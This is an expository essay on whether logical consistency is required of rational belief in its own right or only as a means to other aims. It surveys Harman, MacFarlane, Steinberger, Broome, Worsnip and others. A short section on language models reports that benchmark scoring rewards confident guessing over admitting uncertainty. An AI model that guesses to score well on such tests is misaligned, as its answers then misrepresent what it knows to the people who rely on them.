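# Is logical consistency a requirement of rational belief in its own right, or only a means to other aims?

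## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A set of beliefs is logically consistent if all the beliefs in it could be true together. Most people treat inconsistency as a fault, but philosophers disagree about what kind of fault it is. Rationality may require consistency for its own sake. Alternatively, consistency may just be a result of following the evidence, or it may matter only because inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true. Some philosophers deny that a rational person must always be consistent. The dispute belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief. It has recently extended to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which sometimes give answers that contradict one another.

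### Ali's three beliefs

Ali believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself cannot fly. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but all three could not. Benjamin Kiesewetter and Alex Worsnip use this example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023). They adapted it from Daniel Fogal, who credits it to Jim Pryor.

In this debate, a belief is the all-or-nothing attitude of taking a proposition to be true. Not believing something differs from believing its opposite. For example, a person who has never wondered whether he can fly believes neither that he can nor that he can't. This difference makes three distinct defects possible.

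The simplest kind of inconsistency is a flat contradiction. Ali would contradict himself in this way if he believed both that he can fly and that he cannot (in symbols, *p* and not-*p*). None of his three actual beliefs denies another, and they conflict only when all three are taken together. In a set of thousands of beliefs, it might take a long proof to find such a conflict. Now suppose instead that Ali holds the beliefs about Superman but has no view on whether he can fly. His beliefs are then consistent, but they do not satisfy closure, which requires believing everything that one's beliefs logically imply. His beliefs imply that he can fly, and he has not drawn that conclusion.

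Satisfying closure does not guarantee consistency either, since someone who believed every proposition would satisfy closure and be as inconsistent as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* sets out an extra assumption under which closure does require consistency. The assumption is that nobody can believe and disbelieve a proposition at the same time, where disbelieving it amounts to believing its negation. Ali's beliefs about Superman imply that he can fly, so closure requires him to believe it, but he already believes that he cannot. To satisfy closure while keeping all three beliefs, he would have to believe and disbelieve the same thing, which the assumption rules out.

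### Degrees of confidence

People can also be more or less sure of a proposition, and a credence is that degree of confidence, measured from 0 to 1. A credence is different from a belief about chances. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are language models rational?* that being 99% confident that Paris is in France differs from believing that there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France. Credences have their own standard, probabilistic coherence, which means obeying the axioms of probability. For example, a person's credences in *p* and in not-*p* must add up to 1, so credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.41 in no rain are incoherent.

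Philosophers disagree about how belief relates to credence. According to the Lockean thesis, it is rational to believe a proposition when its probability on the evidence is above a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, this can permit inconsistent beliefs. A more cautious Ali might have evidence that leaves three equally probable possibilities: he is not Superman and cannot fly, though Superman can; he is Superman, but Superman cannot fly; or he is Superman and can fly. Each of the three original propositions is false in exactly one possibility and true in the other two, so its probability is about 0.67. On the Lockean thesis, this Ali may rationally believe all three propositions although they are inconsistent, and his credences can still be probabilistically coherent. Raising the threshold does not remove the problem, because it recurs with a larger set of propositions. The best-known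 example is the preface paradox, in which a careful author believes every claim in a book and also believes that the book contains a mistake.

### Two ways of being irrational

The original Ali seems to have gone wrong in two ways. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, call him Tom and describe the two failings separately. His belief that he is Superman goes against his evidence. He also believes that he cannot fly, which seems to make him irrational in a further way. But his evidence supports this second belief, because he has tried to fly several times and failed. So the further irrationality cannot be a second misjudgment of the evidence.

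Tom's brother, Tim, draws the consequence and believes that he can fly. Tim is less rational than Tom because he has two beliefs that go against the evidence, while Tom has only one. But he is also more rational, because his beliefs agree with one another and Tom's do not. Fogal and Worsnip argue that both verdicts are right and that they concern different kinds of rationality. Substantive rationality means responding correctly to one's reasons, which for belief are mainly evidence. Structural rationality means having attitudes that fit together, whatever the evidence.

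We can judge the structure of someone's beliefs without judging their substance. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief Ravi should give up, and someone with no political views will have no opinion, but all three can see that the combination is faulty.

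In ordinary speech, "fitting together" suggests much more than consistency. In *When Things Fail to Fit Together*, Fogal describes Tam, who believes that Superman can fly, that Superman loves pasta and that she does not care about Superman. These beliefs don't clash, but they don't support each other either. Authors sometimes use "coherence" to mean only the absence of clashes and sometimes to mean this positive support.

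Philosophers dispute the line between structure and substance. John Broome, who has done the most to develop the theory of structural requirements, holds that rationality consists only in meeting those requirements and that responding to reasons is a separate matter. Others, including Kiesewetter, try to explain structural failings as failures to respond to reasons. If they succeed, Tom's second failing involves his evidence after all.

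### Oughts, reasons and where they come from

Kant held that logic teaches how the understanding ought to proceed, and Frege wrote that its laws "prescribe universally how one should think if one is to think at all". Philosophers now question that tradition, largely because Gilbert Harman objected that logic describes relations between propositions and contains no rules for revising beliefs. To answer him, one needs a bridge principle, which states what a fact about logical implication requires of a believer. The crudest example is "If your beliefs imply something, you ought to believe it".

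The word "ought" in that sentence matters because it is strict. Anyone who fails to do what they ought to do has made a mistake. A defeasible reason, by contrast, counts in favour of something but can be outweighed, so a person can have a reason to do something and still be right not to do it. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch is a reason to go, but a medical emergency on the way can outweigh it.

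Fogal, in *Rational Requirements and the Primacy of Pressure*, draws a similar contrast for structural rationality. Suppose you believe *p*, and believe that if *p* then *q*, but you also believe someone has slipped you a drug that severely impairs your reasoning. Fogal thinks you aren't necessarily doing something wrong if you hold back from believing *q*. In his view, attitudes exert a pressure on one another that varies in strength and can meet opposing pressure, whereas most of the literature assumes exceptionless rules. He distinguishes this pressure from the kind that reasons generate, because it comes merely from having the attitudes, whether or not they are justified.

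How strict a requirement is and where it comes from are separate questions. A direct requirement holds in its own right, while a derivative one holds only because of some other norm or aim. A shopkeeper's rule that the till must balance at closing time is derivative, because the balance matters only as a sign that nobody has miscounted or stolen. The rule that a bishop moves diagonally is direct, at least within chess, because no other rule of the game explains it.

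The usual candidates for the norm underlying consistency are the demand to follow one's evidence and the truth norm, according to which a belief is correct only if it is true. Hofweber and colleagues illustrate the truth norm by contrasting belief with imagination. There is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, but a false belief that you are one is defective, even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen.

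The difference between a direct and a derivative requirement is easy to miss in Ali's case, because Ali's beliefs include an unsupported one and a false one as well as being inconsistent. The difference would be clearer if someone held inconsistent beliefs that each fitted the evidence perfectly. That person would still have gone wrong if consistency is a direct requirement, but there would be nothing to criticise if the requirement derives wholly from the demand to follow the evidence. Whether such a set of beliefs can exist is one of the main points in dispute, which is why the preface paradox attracts so much attention.

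### Why Ali need not believe that he can fly

At one moment, Ali believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but has no view on whether he himself can fly. We can state what rationality requires of him in two ways. B stands for "Ali believes that" and R for "rationality requires that".

- Narrow scope: if B(I am Superman) and B(Superman can fly), then R[B(I can fly)].
- Wide scope: R[not both B(I am Superman) and B(Superman can fly) without B(I can fly)].

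In the narrow-scope version, the requirement covers only the last belief. Ali has the other two, so it follows that rationality requires him to believe that he can fly. A wide-scope requirement prohibits a combination of attitudes without specifying which of them to change. Ali can comply either by coming to believe that he can fly or by giving up the belief that he is Superman. Structural rationality requires only that he get out of the combination. Given his evidence, substantive rationality requires him to do so by giving up the belief that he is Superman.

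The same is true of Ali in the first version of the example, where he is convinced that he cannot fly. A wide-scope ban on inconsistent beliefs requires him to drop at least one of his three beliefs, but never to form a new one.

Defenders of wide scope argue that the narrow version lets people create reasons just by adopting beliefs. If there is reason to do what rationality requires, then Ali has given himself a reason to adopt a second absurd belief by adopting the first. Broome points out that every proposition implies itself, so a narrow-scope rule of closure implies that people ought to believe whatever they already believe, however carelessly they formed the belief.

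Defenders of narrow scope reply that the wide version misses a difference in direction: it is more rational to accept a conclusion because you believe the premises than to abandon a premise because you have not yet accepted the conclusion. Many wide-scope theorists agree, but explain the difference by separate rules about what a belief may be based on. Kieran Setiya raises a harder objection about people who cannot change their minds. If Ali cannot give up his beliefs about Superman, he can comply with the wide-scope requirement only by believing that he can fly. If a reason to do something is also a reason to take the necessary means to it, then Ali again has a reason to believe that he can fly. Broome rejects that principle about means. Without this or a similar reply, wide scope avoids the unwanted result only for people who can still revise their beliefs.

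### What a language model's answers are for

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as an ability to simulate many characters. In fine-tuning, developers demonstrate or reward the behaviour they want. On the paper's account, this refines one of those characters, the assistant that users talk to. According to Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024), human reviewers judged responses from its models on criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

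Truth is at most one of several aims in training a language model. Pre-training text often contradicts itself, and a model that predicts it well will reproduce both sides of a contradiction. Later scoring can also work against truthfulness. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe that most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty.

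If consistency matters to people because they are trying to believe truths, it may not matter in the same way for a system trained like this. Hofweber and colleagues call something irrational if it breaks norms of rationality, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational if it is not subject to those norms at all, like a toaster. An inconsistent model could be either, and which it is depends partly on why consistency is required of anyone.

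### The main answers

Five answers dominate the debate. One reply to Harman weakens the bridge principle, so that logic gives believers only a defeasible reason to be consistent. Broome and Worsnip defend direct requirements to be consistent. Niko Kolodny argues that consistency is a by-product of following the evidence, while others explain it by the aim of believing truths. David Christensen and others think that rational beliefs can be inconsistent. Some of these views are compatible. A requirement can be both direct and defeasible, for example, because its source doesn't settle its strength. The views disagree most clearly about whether it is rational to hold inconsistent beliefs that all fit the evidence.

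| Answer | What is wrong with Ali's three beliefs | What if every belief in an inconsistent set fitted the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Defeasible reason | They go against a reason to be consistent, and nothing outweighs it | The reason would remain, but a weightier one could defeat it |
| Direct requirement | The combination breaks a requirement of structural rationality | The believer would still be irrational |
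| By-product of evidence | At least one of them lacks support from the evidence | Nothing would be wrong, but Kolodny denies that this can happen |
| Means to truth | At least one of them must be false | There would still be a false belief, a cost to weigh against the true beliefs lost by revising |
| No general requirement | The belief that he is Superman is unreasonable; inconsistency is not always a further fault | The believer could be fully rational |

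## Logic as a source of defeasible reasons

Modus ponens, the best-known rule of logic, is the fact that *p* and "if *p* then *q*" together imply *q*. It contains nothing about belief or about when to change one's mind. Harman (1984) based a challenge on this observation and developed it in *Change in View* (1986). Unlike logic, a theory of reasoning would deal with events in people's minds and guide people in forming, keeping and dropping beliefs. Harman suspected that the link between logic and good reasoning seems obvious only because people confuse the two.

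He did not deny that there could be a link, but he wanted someone to state it. The natural place to look is truth. If all of someone's beliefs are true, so is everything they imply, and if the beliefs are inconsistent, at least one of them is false. This suggests two principles:

- The implication principle: if your beliefs imply a proposition, you ought to believe it.
- The consistency principle: you ought to avoid having inconsistent beliefs.

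The implication principle turns closure into an obligation. Harman thought that neither principle holds without exception.

Some logicians answer that newer formal systems do describe how beliefs should change in response to new information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the normative status of logic replies that these systems typically presuppose some answer to Harman's question. For example, a system that makes consistency a goal of every revision cannot be used to explain why it should be the goal.

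### Harman's objections

Suppose you believe that the library opens on Mondays and that today is Monday. You arrive and find it closed. Your beliefs imply that the library is open, but it would be absurd to believe that. You should conclude that you have the wrong day or that the library has changed its hours. The implication principle does not allow you to drop a premise. It also faces Broome's objection that it would oblige people to believe whatever they already believe.

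Most of what our beliefs imply is also useless. Steinberger (2017), in *Consequence and normative guidance*, gives the example of a person who believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria. This belief implies that Vienna is the capital of Austria or Stalin was a lizard, and it has infinitely many consequences like that. People with limited time and memory should not fill their minds with such things, advice that Harman called "clutter avoidance". One might reply that people believe all these consequences implicitly. Harman granted that implicit beliefs take up no room, but held that principles of inference are about revising explicit ones.

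Other consequences are interesting but too hard for anyone to derive. A few axioms generate most of the arithmetic of whole numbers, but some of the theorems that follow from them may have no proof with fewer steps than there are protons in the visible universe. According to the implication principle, anyone who believes the axioms ought to believe those theorems too. If people can only be obliged to do what they can do, the principle is false.

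The consistency principle has its own exceptions, because people sometimes know that their beliefs conflict and have no good way to repair them. The author in the preface paradox is one example. Another comes from the sentence "This sentence is not true". Most people accept that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes them, so that "Snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white. Applying this rule to "This sentence is not true" produces a contradiction, and logicians still disagree about how to resolve it. *Another way logic might be normative* (Evershed 2021) quotes Harman's advice to non-logicians to admit that our beliefs about truth are inconsistent and "try not to exploit the inconsistency".

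### Checking 138 beliefs

Even people who want to be consistent may be unable to find out whether they are. Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) gives an extreme illustration using a truth table, which lists every way of assigning "true" or "false" to a set of basic propositions, one assignment per row. Beliefs built from those propositions are consistent if they all come out true in at least one row. A table for one proposition has two rows, and each further proposition doubles the number.

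A truth table for 138 logically independent propositions has 2^138 rows, or about 3.5 × 10^41, and most people have far more than 138 beliefs. Cherniak imagined a computer that could check a row in the time light takes to cross a proton, and he let it run for twenty billion years, which was then an estimate of the age of the universe. It would not finish, because if a proton is 10^-15 metres across, light crosses it in about 3.3 × 10^-24 seconds, and the whole table would take some 37 billion years.

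Truth tables are slow, however, and there are often shortcuts. Anyone can see that 138 beliefs about 138 unrelated matters are consistent, and software can settle many problems with thousands of propositions. But no known method is fast in every case. Computer scientists call the general problem satisfiability, and in 1971 Stephen Cook proved that it is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, because checking it takes only one row of the truth table. But a fast method for finding solutions in every case would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check, including breaking most modern encryption. Few computer scientists believe that such a method exists. For beliefs about "all" and "some", Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method, fast or slow, settles every case.

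A person with few beliefs might still manage to be consistent, and others might be consistent by luck. But nobody with an ordinary number of beliefs could be sure of having succeeded, which makes the consistency principle a poor instruction.

### MacFarlane's eighteen principles

Harman's objections count against two crude principles, and a better bridge principle might avoid them. John MacFarlane set out the alternatives systematically in a paper of 2004, which he never published but which has shaped the debate since. He varied three features of the implication principle:

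- Type of demand: the thinker ought to do something, may do it, or has a reason to do it.
- Polarity: the demand is to believe the conclusion, or only not to disbelieve it.
- Scope: the demand covers the conclusion alone (narrow scope), the whole combination of attitudes (wide scope), or premises and conclusion separately.

Suppose Ali believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. With the last kind of scope, if he *ought* to believe both of these things, then he ought to believe that he can fly. But he ought not to believe that he is Superman, so the principle does not require him to believe that he can fly.

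Three types of demand, two polarities and three kinds of scope combine to give eighteen principles. Each has variants that cover only the implications a thinker knows or believes to hold. Evershed counts seventy-two by including such variants and principles about degrees of confidence.

MacFarlane tested the candidates against Harman's objections and added some tests of his own, including strictness. A person might believe that it is raining and that the match is off if it is raining, but disbelieve that the match is off. MacFarlane thinks this person has made a mistake, whatever other reasons they may have. A principle that only gives people a reason to respect logic does not guarantee that the person is mistaken.

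The table puts four of the principles through the main tests. *C* stands for any conclusion.

| Principle | Lets you drop a premise? | Avoids clutter? | Can people follow it? | Permits the preface author's beliefs? | Strict in simple cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If your beliefs imply *C*, you ought to believe *C* | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| If you know that your beliefs imply *C*, you ought to believe *C* | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
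| If some propositions imply *C*, you ought not to believe them all and disbelieve *C* | Yes | Yes | Not always | No | Yes |
| If you believe that some propositions imply *C*, and you have reason to consider *C*, you have reason either to believe *C* or not to believe them all | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Limiting the principle to known implications solves the problem of impossibly long proofs but little else. People know that the claim that Vienna is the capital implies the silly claim about Stalin, so the problem of clutter remains. MacFarlane also thinks that, under this restriction, the less logic people knew, the freer they would be to believe whatever they pleased, even though one reason to learn logic is to find out what we should have believed all along.

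The ban on disbelieving a conclusion while believing its premises is close to the consistency principle. If disbelieving the conclusion amounts to believing its negation, then anyone who breaks the ban has inconsistent beliefs. The ban gives the right result in the closed library example, since you can comply by giving up the belief that today is Monday. But it does not always work as an instruction, because someone could disbelieve a theorem whose proof is too long for anyone to find, and would never learn that they had broken the ban.

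This ban is also too lenient, because it allows someone to believe *p* and believe *q* but refuse to take any view on "*p* and *q*". MacFarlane calls such a person logically obtuse.

### The weaker principle and its price

Steinberger arrives at the principle in the last row of the table by revising the implication principle to meet one objection at a time. He limits it to implications the thinker believes in, so proofs beyond the thinker's reach no longer matter. He gives it wide scope, so people can satisfy it by dropping a premise. Wide scope also answers Broome's objection, because nobody can break an obligation to "believe *p* if you believe *p*".

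To avoid cluttering the mind with trivial consequences, Steinberger adds that the thinker must be considering the conclusion or have reason to consider it. The second alternative covers people who deliberately avoid thinking about a conclusion, such as a philosopher who knows that her theory has a damaging consequence. The reason to consider a conclusion must be independent of the fact that it follows, because otherwise the thinker would have reason to consider every trivial consequence.

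These repairs leave only the preface paradox, which Steinberger handles by replacing "ought" with "has reason to". An author has a reason to believe that her whole book is correct, because that follows from her individual claims, but she has a stronger reason to believe that it contains a mistake, since carefully written books usually do. She can therefore respect logic and still reject the conclusion that the whole book is correct.

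Steinberger later adjusts the condition about believing that an implication holds, because most people have never thought about logical implication as such. In the final version, the condition is that the conclusion follows in the thinker's best estimation. A person who knows they are bad at logic may do best to rely on a friend who is good at it.

This amounts to a reason to be consistent if, as before, nobody can believe and disbelieve the same thing at once. Ali then has a reason either to believe that he can fly or to give up one of his beliefs about Superman, and either change would end the inconsistency.

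Because this principle gives only defeasible reasons, Ali could keep all three beliefs without fault if he had a strong enough reason on the other side. Many people find that hard to accept. Steinberger answers that the weight of the reason to respect logic varies with the situation. When only a few beliefs are involved, it outweighs any modesty about one's own fallibility, and the weaker principle works much like an "ought". Modesty can outweigh it only with large bodies of belief, such as a whole book.

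Evershed objects that the number of beliefs is not what matters. Suppose someone believes that 1 is smaller than 2, that 2 is smaller than 3, and so on up to 10,000. On learning that "smaller than" is transitive, this person plainly ought to believe that 1 is smaller than 10,000, although the argument has thousands of premises. Conversely, Evershed describes a puzzle with only three propositions: you know that you are reading; if you know that, you also know that you are not a brain in a vat being fed illusions; and you do not know that you are not a brain in a vat. The three are inconsistent, but each has strong support.

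The example with numbers shows that Steinberger needs a better measure, and the total doubt in the premises provides one. It separates the arithmetic from the book, because thousands of certain premises add up to no doubt, while a few hundred slightly uncertain ones can add up to a great deal. Hartry Field has turned this idea into a principle about credences. The measure also bears on Evershed's brain-in-a-vat puzzle. Three propositions that cannot all be true cannot each have a probability above two-thirds, so anyone who believes all three believes at least one that is fairly doubtful. The author of a long book, by contrast, can be nearly certain of every claim in it. The puzzle may therefore call for suspending judgement on one of the three propositions, even if nobody can agree on which.

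According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some philosophers think that the author has no logical reason to believe that her whole book is correct, not even an outweighed one. They agree about what she should believe with those who think she has an outweighed reason, so the disagreement is difficult to settle. One possible test is whether she has anything to make up for after going against the supposed reason. A person who misses lunch with a friend because of an emergency still owes the friend an explanation. If the author has nothing comparable to make up for, it is less plausible that she had a reason and overrode it.

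### How much Harman conceded

Harman himself accepted a principle much like Steinberger's. According to his Principle of Immediate Implication in *Change in View*, the fact that one's beliefs immediately imply *P* "can be a reason to believe *P*". The word "immediately" excludes conclusions a person could reach only through a long proof, and "can be" allows for cases where believing *P* would only clutter the mind or where one should drop a premise instead.

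Harman also formulated a matching principle for inconsistency, on which people have a reason to avoid believing things they recognise to be inconsistent. Orilia (2022), in *A new bridge principle for the normativity of logic*, takes him to reject it because rational people sometimes knowingly keep inconsistent beliefs. But people can have this reason without always having to act on it, so those cases do not show that the reason is missing. In the advice about truth that Evershed quotes, Harman tells people to agree that the inconsistency is "undesirable", and it is hard to see why they should agree if there is no reason to avoid it.

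This leaves a narrower disagreement about whether logic has any special role. A person who believes that something is red but disbelieves that it is coloured has gone wrong in much the same way as someone who violates modus ponens, even though "red implies coloured" is not a truth of logic in the usual sense. Harman concluded that logic is not "specially relevant" to reasoning. His opponents can accept this and widen their principles to cover every kind of necessary implication. This is a small concession if their concern is whether people should have beliefs that can all be true, since being red and having no colour is as impossible as a formal contradiction.

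### Guidance, evaluation and blame

MacFarlane's tests are in tension. A principle that people can follow must allow for their ignorance, but one that does so seems to reward ignorance. Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, argues that no principle could pass all the tests, because the tests belong to three different uses of norms.

He explains the difference with an example from ethics. You lend a friend your bicycle to get to work because her car has broken down, and she dies in an accident on the way. Some utilitarians hold that an action is right only if no available alternative would produce more happiness. By that standard, lending the bicycle was wrong. But nobody would blame you, and you could not have used the standard to decide, because you had no way of knowing what would happen.

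Steinberger distinguishes three kinds of norm. A directive guides someone's decisions. An evaluation is a standard for judging an act or a state of mind from outside, whether or not anyone could have met it. An appraisal is a basis for praising or blaming a person, and depends on what we could reasonably expect of them. For example, a teacher might excuse a first-year student for missing an implication but criticise a professional logician for the same oversight.

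Distinguishing these uses removes much of the conflict. Cherniak's calculation is a problem for directives and for most appraisals, but not for evaluations. Someone with an undetectable inconsistency among thousands of beliefs falls short of an unattainable ideal, but does not deserve blame for it. MacFarlane's complaint about ignorance applies to evaluations, since an ideal should not become easier to meet when people know less. It does not apply to directives, because people can act only on the logic they know.

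Harman wanted a theory of reasoning to give advice that people could follow, so he was asking about directives, whereas MacFarlane and Field mostly defended standards of evaluation. Steinberger concludes that Harman could be right that logic gives us no useful instructions even if MacFarlane and Field are right that it supplies an ideal.

Consistency can then be strict as an evaluation and defeasible as a directive. Steinberger thinks the evaluation has to be strict. The preface paradox doesn't undermine this, because we evaluate a single belief by whether it is true (or perhaps known), and by that standard the preface writer has already gone wrong somewhere, however careful she was. As a directive, consistency provides a reason that good evidence can outweigh. This is an attractive way to keep both intuitions, but it makes the strict version look less independent. If the ideal is to have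 only true beliefs, every inconsistent set already falls short of it, and a separate ideal of consistency may add nothing.

### Starting from invalid arguments

Evershed thinks the search for a directive should start with invalid arguments, those whose premises do not imply their conclusions. He asks what an argument's invalidity means for a thinker, whereas everyone else in the debate has asked what its validity means. Suppose someone reasons that Hypatia is mortal, that she is mortal if she is a woman, and that she is therefore a woman. The conclusion is true, but this person should not have reached it this way.

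Evershed's rule is that you ought not to form a belief by deducing it from premises that, in your best estimation, do not imply it. You may still believe it on other grounds. For example, the sun's having risen every morning so far does not imply that it will rise tomorrow, but the rule permits you to expect the sunrise by induction. Because the rule never requires anyone to believe anything, it does not require people to fill their minds with trivial consequences of their beliefs, or the preface author to believe that every claim in the book is true. It can therefore be a strict "ought".

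The rule makes sense only if failed attempts at deduction count as deduction. Otherwise it would prohibit validly deducing what does not follow, which is impossible. Evershed supports this broader use of "deduction" with an argument from Ernest Sosa. If only valid inferences counted, a hopeless reasoner would be as reliable at deduction as a brilliant logician, because none of the hopeless reasoner's mistakes would count as deductions.

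Evershed's directive rarely changes how people reason, however, because those who have already judged that a conclusion does not follow seldom go on to deduce it. His parallel rules for evaluation and appraisal are more useful because they cover people who reason badly without noticing.

As Evershed acknowledges, the proposal has a more serious limitation for the question of consistency, because facts about invalidity restrict how people may form beliefs but not which beliefs they may hold together. Ali could have arrived at each of his three beliefs without making an invalid deduction. If Evershed is right, logic governs reasoning, but his rules give Ali no reason to be consistent.

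### When everything follows

Orilia accepts Steinberger's focus on directives but thinks Steinberger left out a test. In classical logic, inconsistent beliefs imply every proposition. A thirsty traveller in a country where many fountains are unsafe might have inconsistent beliefs on some other subject, from which she can derive both *p* and not-*p*. From *p* it follows that either *p* is true or the water is safe. Adding not-*p* rules out the first option, so her beliefs imply that the water is safe.

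Nobody should drink because of that argument. But the traveller can see that the conclusion follows and has an urgent interest in it, so Steinberger's principle gives him a reason to believe it unless he gives up a premise. If his inconsistency is one that a rational person may keep, he has no premise to give up. Steinberger could reply that the traveller has an equally good reason to believe that the water is unsafe, because that also follows, and that the two reasons cancel out. The traveller would then be as undecided as he should be. Orilia thinks it is wrong to count such an argument as a reason at all.

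He therefore revises the tests so that strictness applies to every implication a person acknowledges and cares about, even the less obvious ones, unless the implication is "dismissible". An implication is dismissible for someone if every argument they have for it is blocked. An argument is blocked if it is explosive, meaning that the person could turn it into an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion just by swapping the propositions in it. It is also blocked if the person accepts a separate argument for the opposite conclusion that seems to them at least as valid.

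Orilia excludes dismissible implications and then restores the "ought". His example is a man who wants to visit Mary, believes that she is in London or Paris, and learns that she is not in Paris. The man ought to believe that she is in London or give up one of the beliefs that imply it. The preface author has no such obligation, because her evidence that the book contains a mistake blocks the argument that everything in it is correct.

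But Ali can escape Orilia's "ought" in the same way. He has an argument that he can fly: he is Superman, and Superman can fly. He also has a valid argument that he cannot: if he could, he would have succeeded by now, and he has always failed. Each argument blocks the other, so the "ought" lapses when a person believes the premises and disbelieves the conclusion, which is the kind of case where strictness seemed most compelling. Orilia's principle prevents an inconsistency from spreading to other subjects, but it does not require anyone to remove it.

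### Whether the norm comes from logic at all

Gillian Russell, a philosopher of logic, accepts that people may have reasons to respect implications but denies that these reasons come from logic. In *Logic Isn't Normative* (2020), she argues that logic becomes relevant to what we ought to believe only in combination with norms from elsewhere. A train timetable contains no obligations, but if you have promised to be in Edinburgh by noon, it helps determine when you ought to leave. In the same way, the fact that certain beliefs cannot all be true matters to someone who ought to avoid false beliefs.

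Evershed replies that Russell is answering a different question. A bridge principle can be correct even if an outside norm helps to explain why, and Russell agrees. Russell's claim is compatible with there being a defeasible reason to be consistent, but if that reason depends on a norm about truth, the requirement to be consistent is derivative.

A more ambitious reply draws on a tradition that some historians trace to Kant and Frege. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains the idea by comparing traffic rules with the rules of chess. Someone who ignores traffic rules is still driving, but someone who persistently ignores the rules of chess is no longer playing chess. On this view, logic is to thinking what those rules are to chess. People can make logical mistakes and still count as thinkers, as long as they can recognise the mistakes when someone points them out. No further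 aim, such as truth, would be needed to explain why logic has authority over them.

Catarina Dutilh Novaes, by contrast, argues that the norms of logic come from conversation. On her account, people who assert something in a debate have to defend what follows from it or withdraw the assertion, and the standards for private reasoning come from this practice. The consistency requirement would then be derivative again, but its source would be dialogue rather than truth.

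Even if Russell is right, consistency could still be a requirement of rationality in its own right, because her argument concerns what logic can establish by itself. Broome and Worsnip can agree that logic prescribes nothing and still hold that rationality requires people to have consistent beliefs. On this view, logic determines only which sets of beliefs are consistent.

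## Consistency as a requirement in its own right

Broome and Worsnip argue for a direct requirement to be consistent, starting with people like Ravi, who condemns all taxes but accepts income taxes. Others can see that he has gone wrong whatever their own politics, and without knowing what he has read or heard. They barely need to know what a tax is, because the same pattern of views would be faulty on any subject.

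Worsnip, in *Coherence*, contrasts this pattern with beliefs that only look odd together. Suppose someone believes that the cat has muddy paws and that it has not been outside. These beliefs fit together if the cat has been playing in a tub of mud inside the house. No discovery of that sort could make Ravi's beliefs fit together.

We have to know something about the evidence to criticise a belief as badly supported. We can criticise Ravi for holding two inconsistent beliefs without knowing any of the evidence, which suggests that his fault is of a different sort. But perhaps no evidence could ever support both beliefs. Then we can tell in advance that at least one of them lacks support, just as we can tell in advance that at least one is false. Kolodny explains inconsistency in this way.

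Defenders of a direct requirement could close the gap by finding attitudes that are each reasonable but irrational together. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structural rationality includes an example that Julia Staffel has discussed. Suppose the evidence permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in rain, and so either 0.4 or 0.39 in no rain. Someone could then have a credence of 0.61 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. Each credence is permitted, but the two add up to 1.01.

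All-or-nothing beliefs may work the same way. Some philosophers think that two careful jurors can reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence without either being unreasonable. If so, a juror who reached both verdicts would be irrational even though each belief was reasonable on its own. Opponents reply that evidence never allows this kind of choice. On their view, vague evidence calls for an imprecise credence, and jurors who could go either way should suspend judgement. The case for a direct requirement is therefore stronger if evidence sometimes permits more than one response.

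Broome also argues from the idea that a person's rationality depends only on what is in their mind. Lois is about to eat a piece of fish that, unknown to her, contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she is not irrational if she does. Broome concludes that rationality cannot consist in responding to reasons and must lie in relations among a person's own attitudes. His opponents answer that rationality requires people to respond only to the reasons their evidence makes available to them. On that view too, Lois is rational to eat the fish, so the example does not favour Broome.

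Broome and Worsnip defend a narrower requirement than "never have inconsistent beliefs". Broome sees a difficulty in condemning people for inconsistencies that only a complex proof would reveal, and Worsnip has argued that the preface author is not structurally irrational. Both need a way to tell which inconsistencies violate the requirement.

### What makes beliefs clash

Broome says he has no general method for identifying the requirements of rationality and relies largely on intuition. Daoust (2023), in *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence*, counts at least twenty-five proposed requirements, including bans on contradictory beliefs and on preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. He doubts that anyone has found what they have in common.

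In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip proposes that attitudes clash if part of what it is to have them is to be disposed to give up at least one when fully aware of having them all. People are not fully aware in this sense if they are deceiving themselves or keeping two beliefs in separate compartments of the mind. They can therefore have clashing attitudes as long as they don't consider them together.

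Worsnip gives the example of Fabian, who thinks he is extremely attractive to women, although he would admit, if he dwelt on it, that his evidence for this is poor. He keeps the belief by going for a drive with loud music on when the thought comes up. But if he calmly announced that all the evidence was against his being attractive and that he was attractive anyway, we would think he was joking or only hoped it was true. Similarly, if Ravi carefully considered his two beliefs about taxes together and felt no need to change either, we might suspect that he was repeating slogans.

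Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, think this gets the explanation backwards. People who notice that they believe both *p* and not-*p* see that they must give up at least one of the beliefs and reason about which, rather than simply finding that one fades. If they revise because they see the clash, the clash cannot consist in the disposition to revise. In his later book, *Fitting Things Together* (2021), Worsnip presents the proposal as a test for clashing attitudes and stays neutral on whether it also defines them.

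Fullhart and Martinez look for the explanation in the relation between attitudes and the world. A belief fits the world if it is true, and an intention fits if the person carries it out. A person's attitudes are coherent if there is a logically possible world where:

1. every one of the attitudes fits, and
2. the person still has exactly those attitudes and lacks the ones they actually lack.

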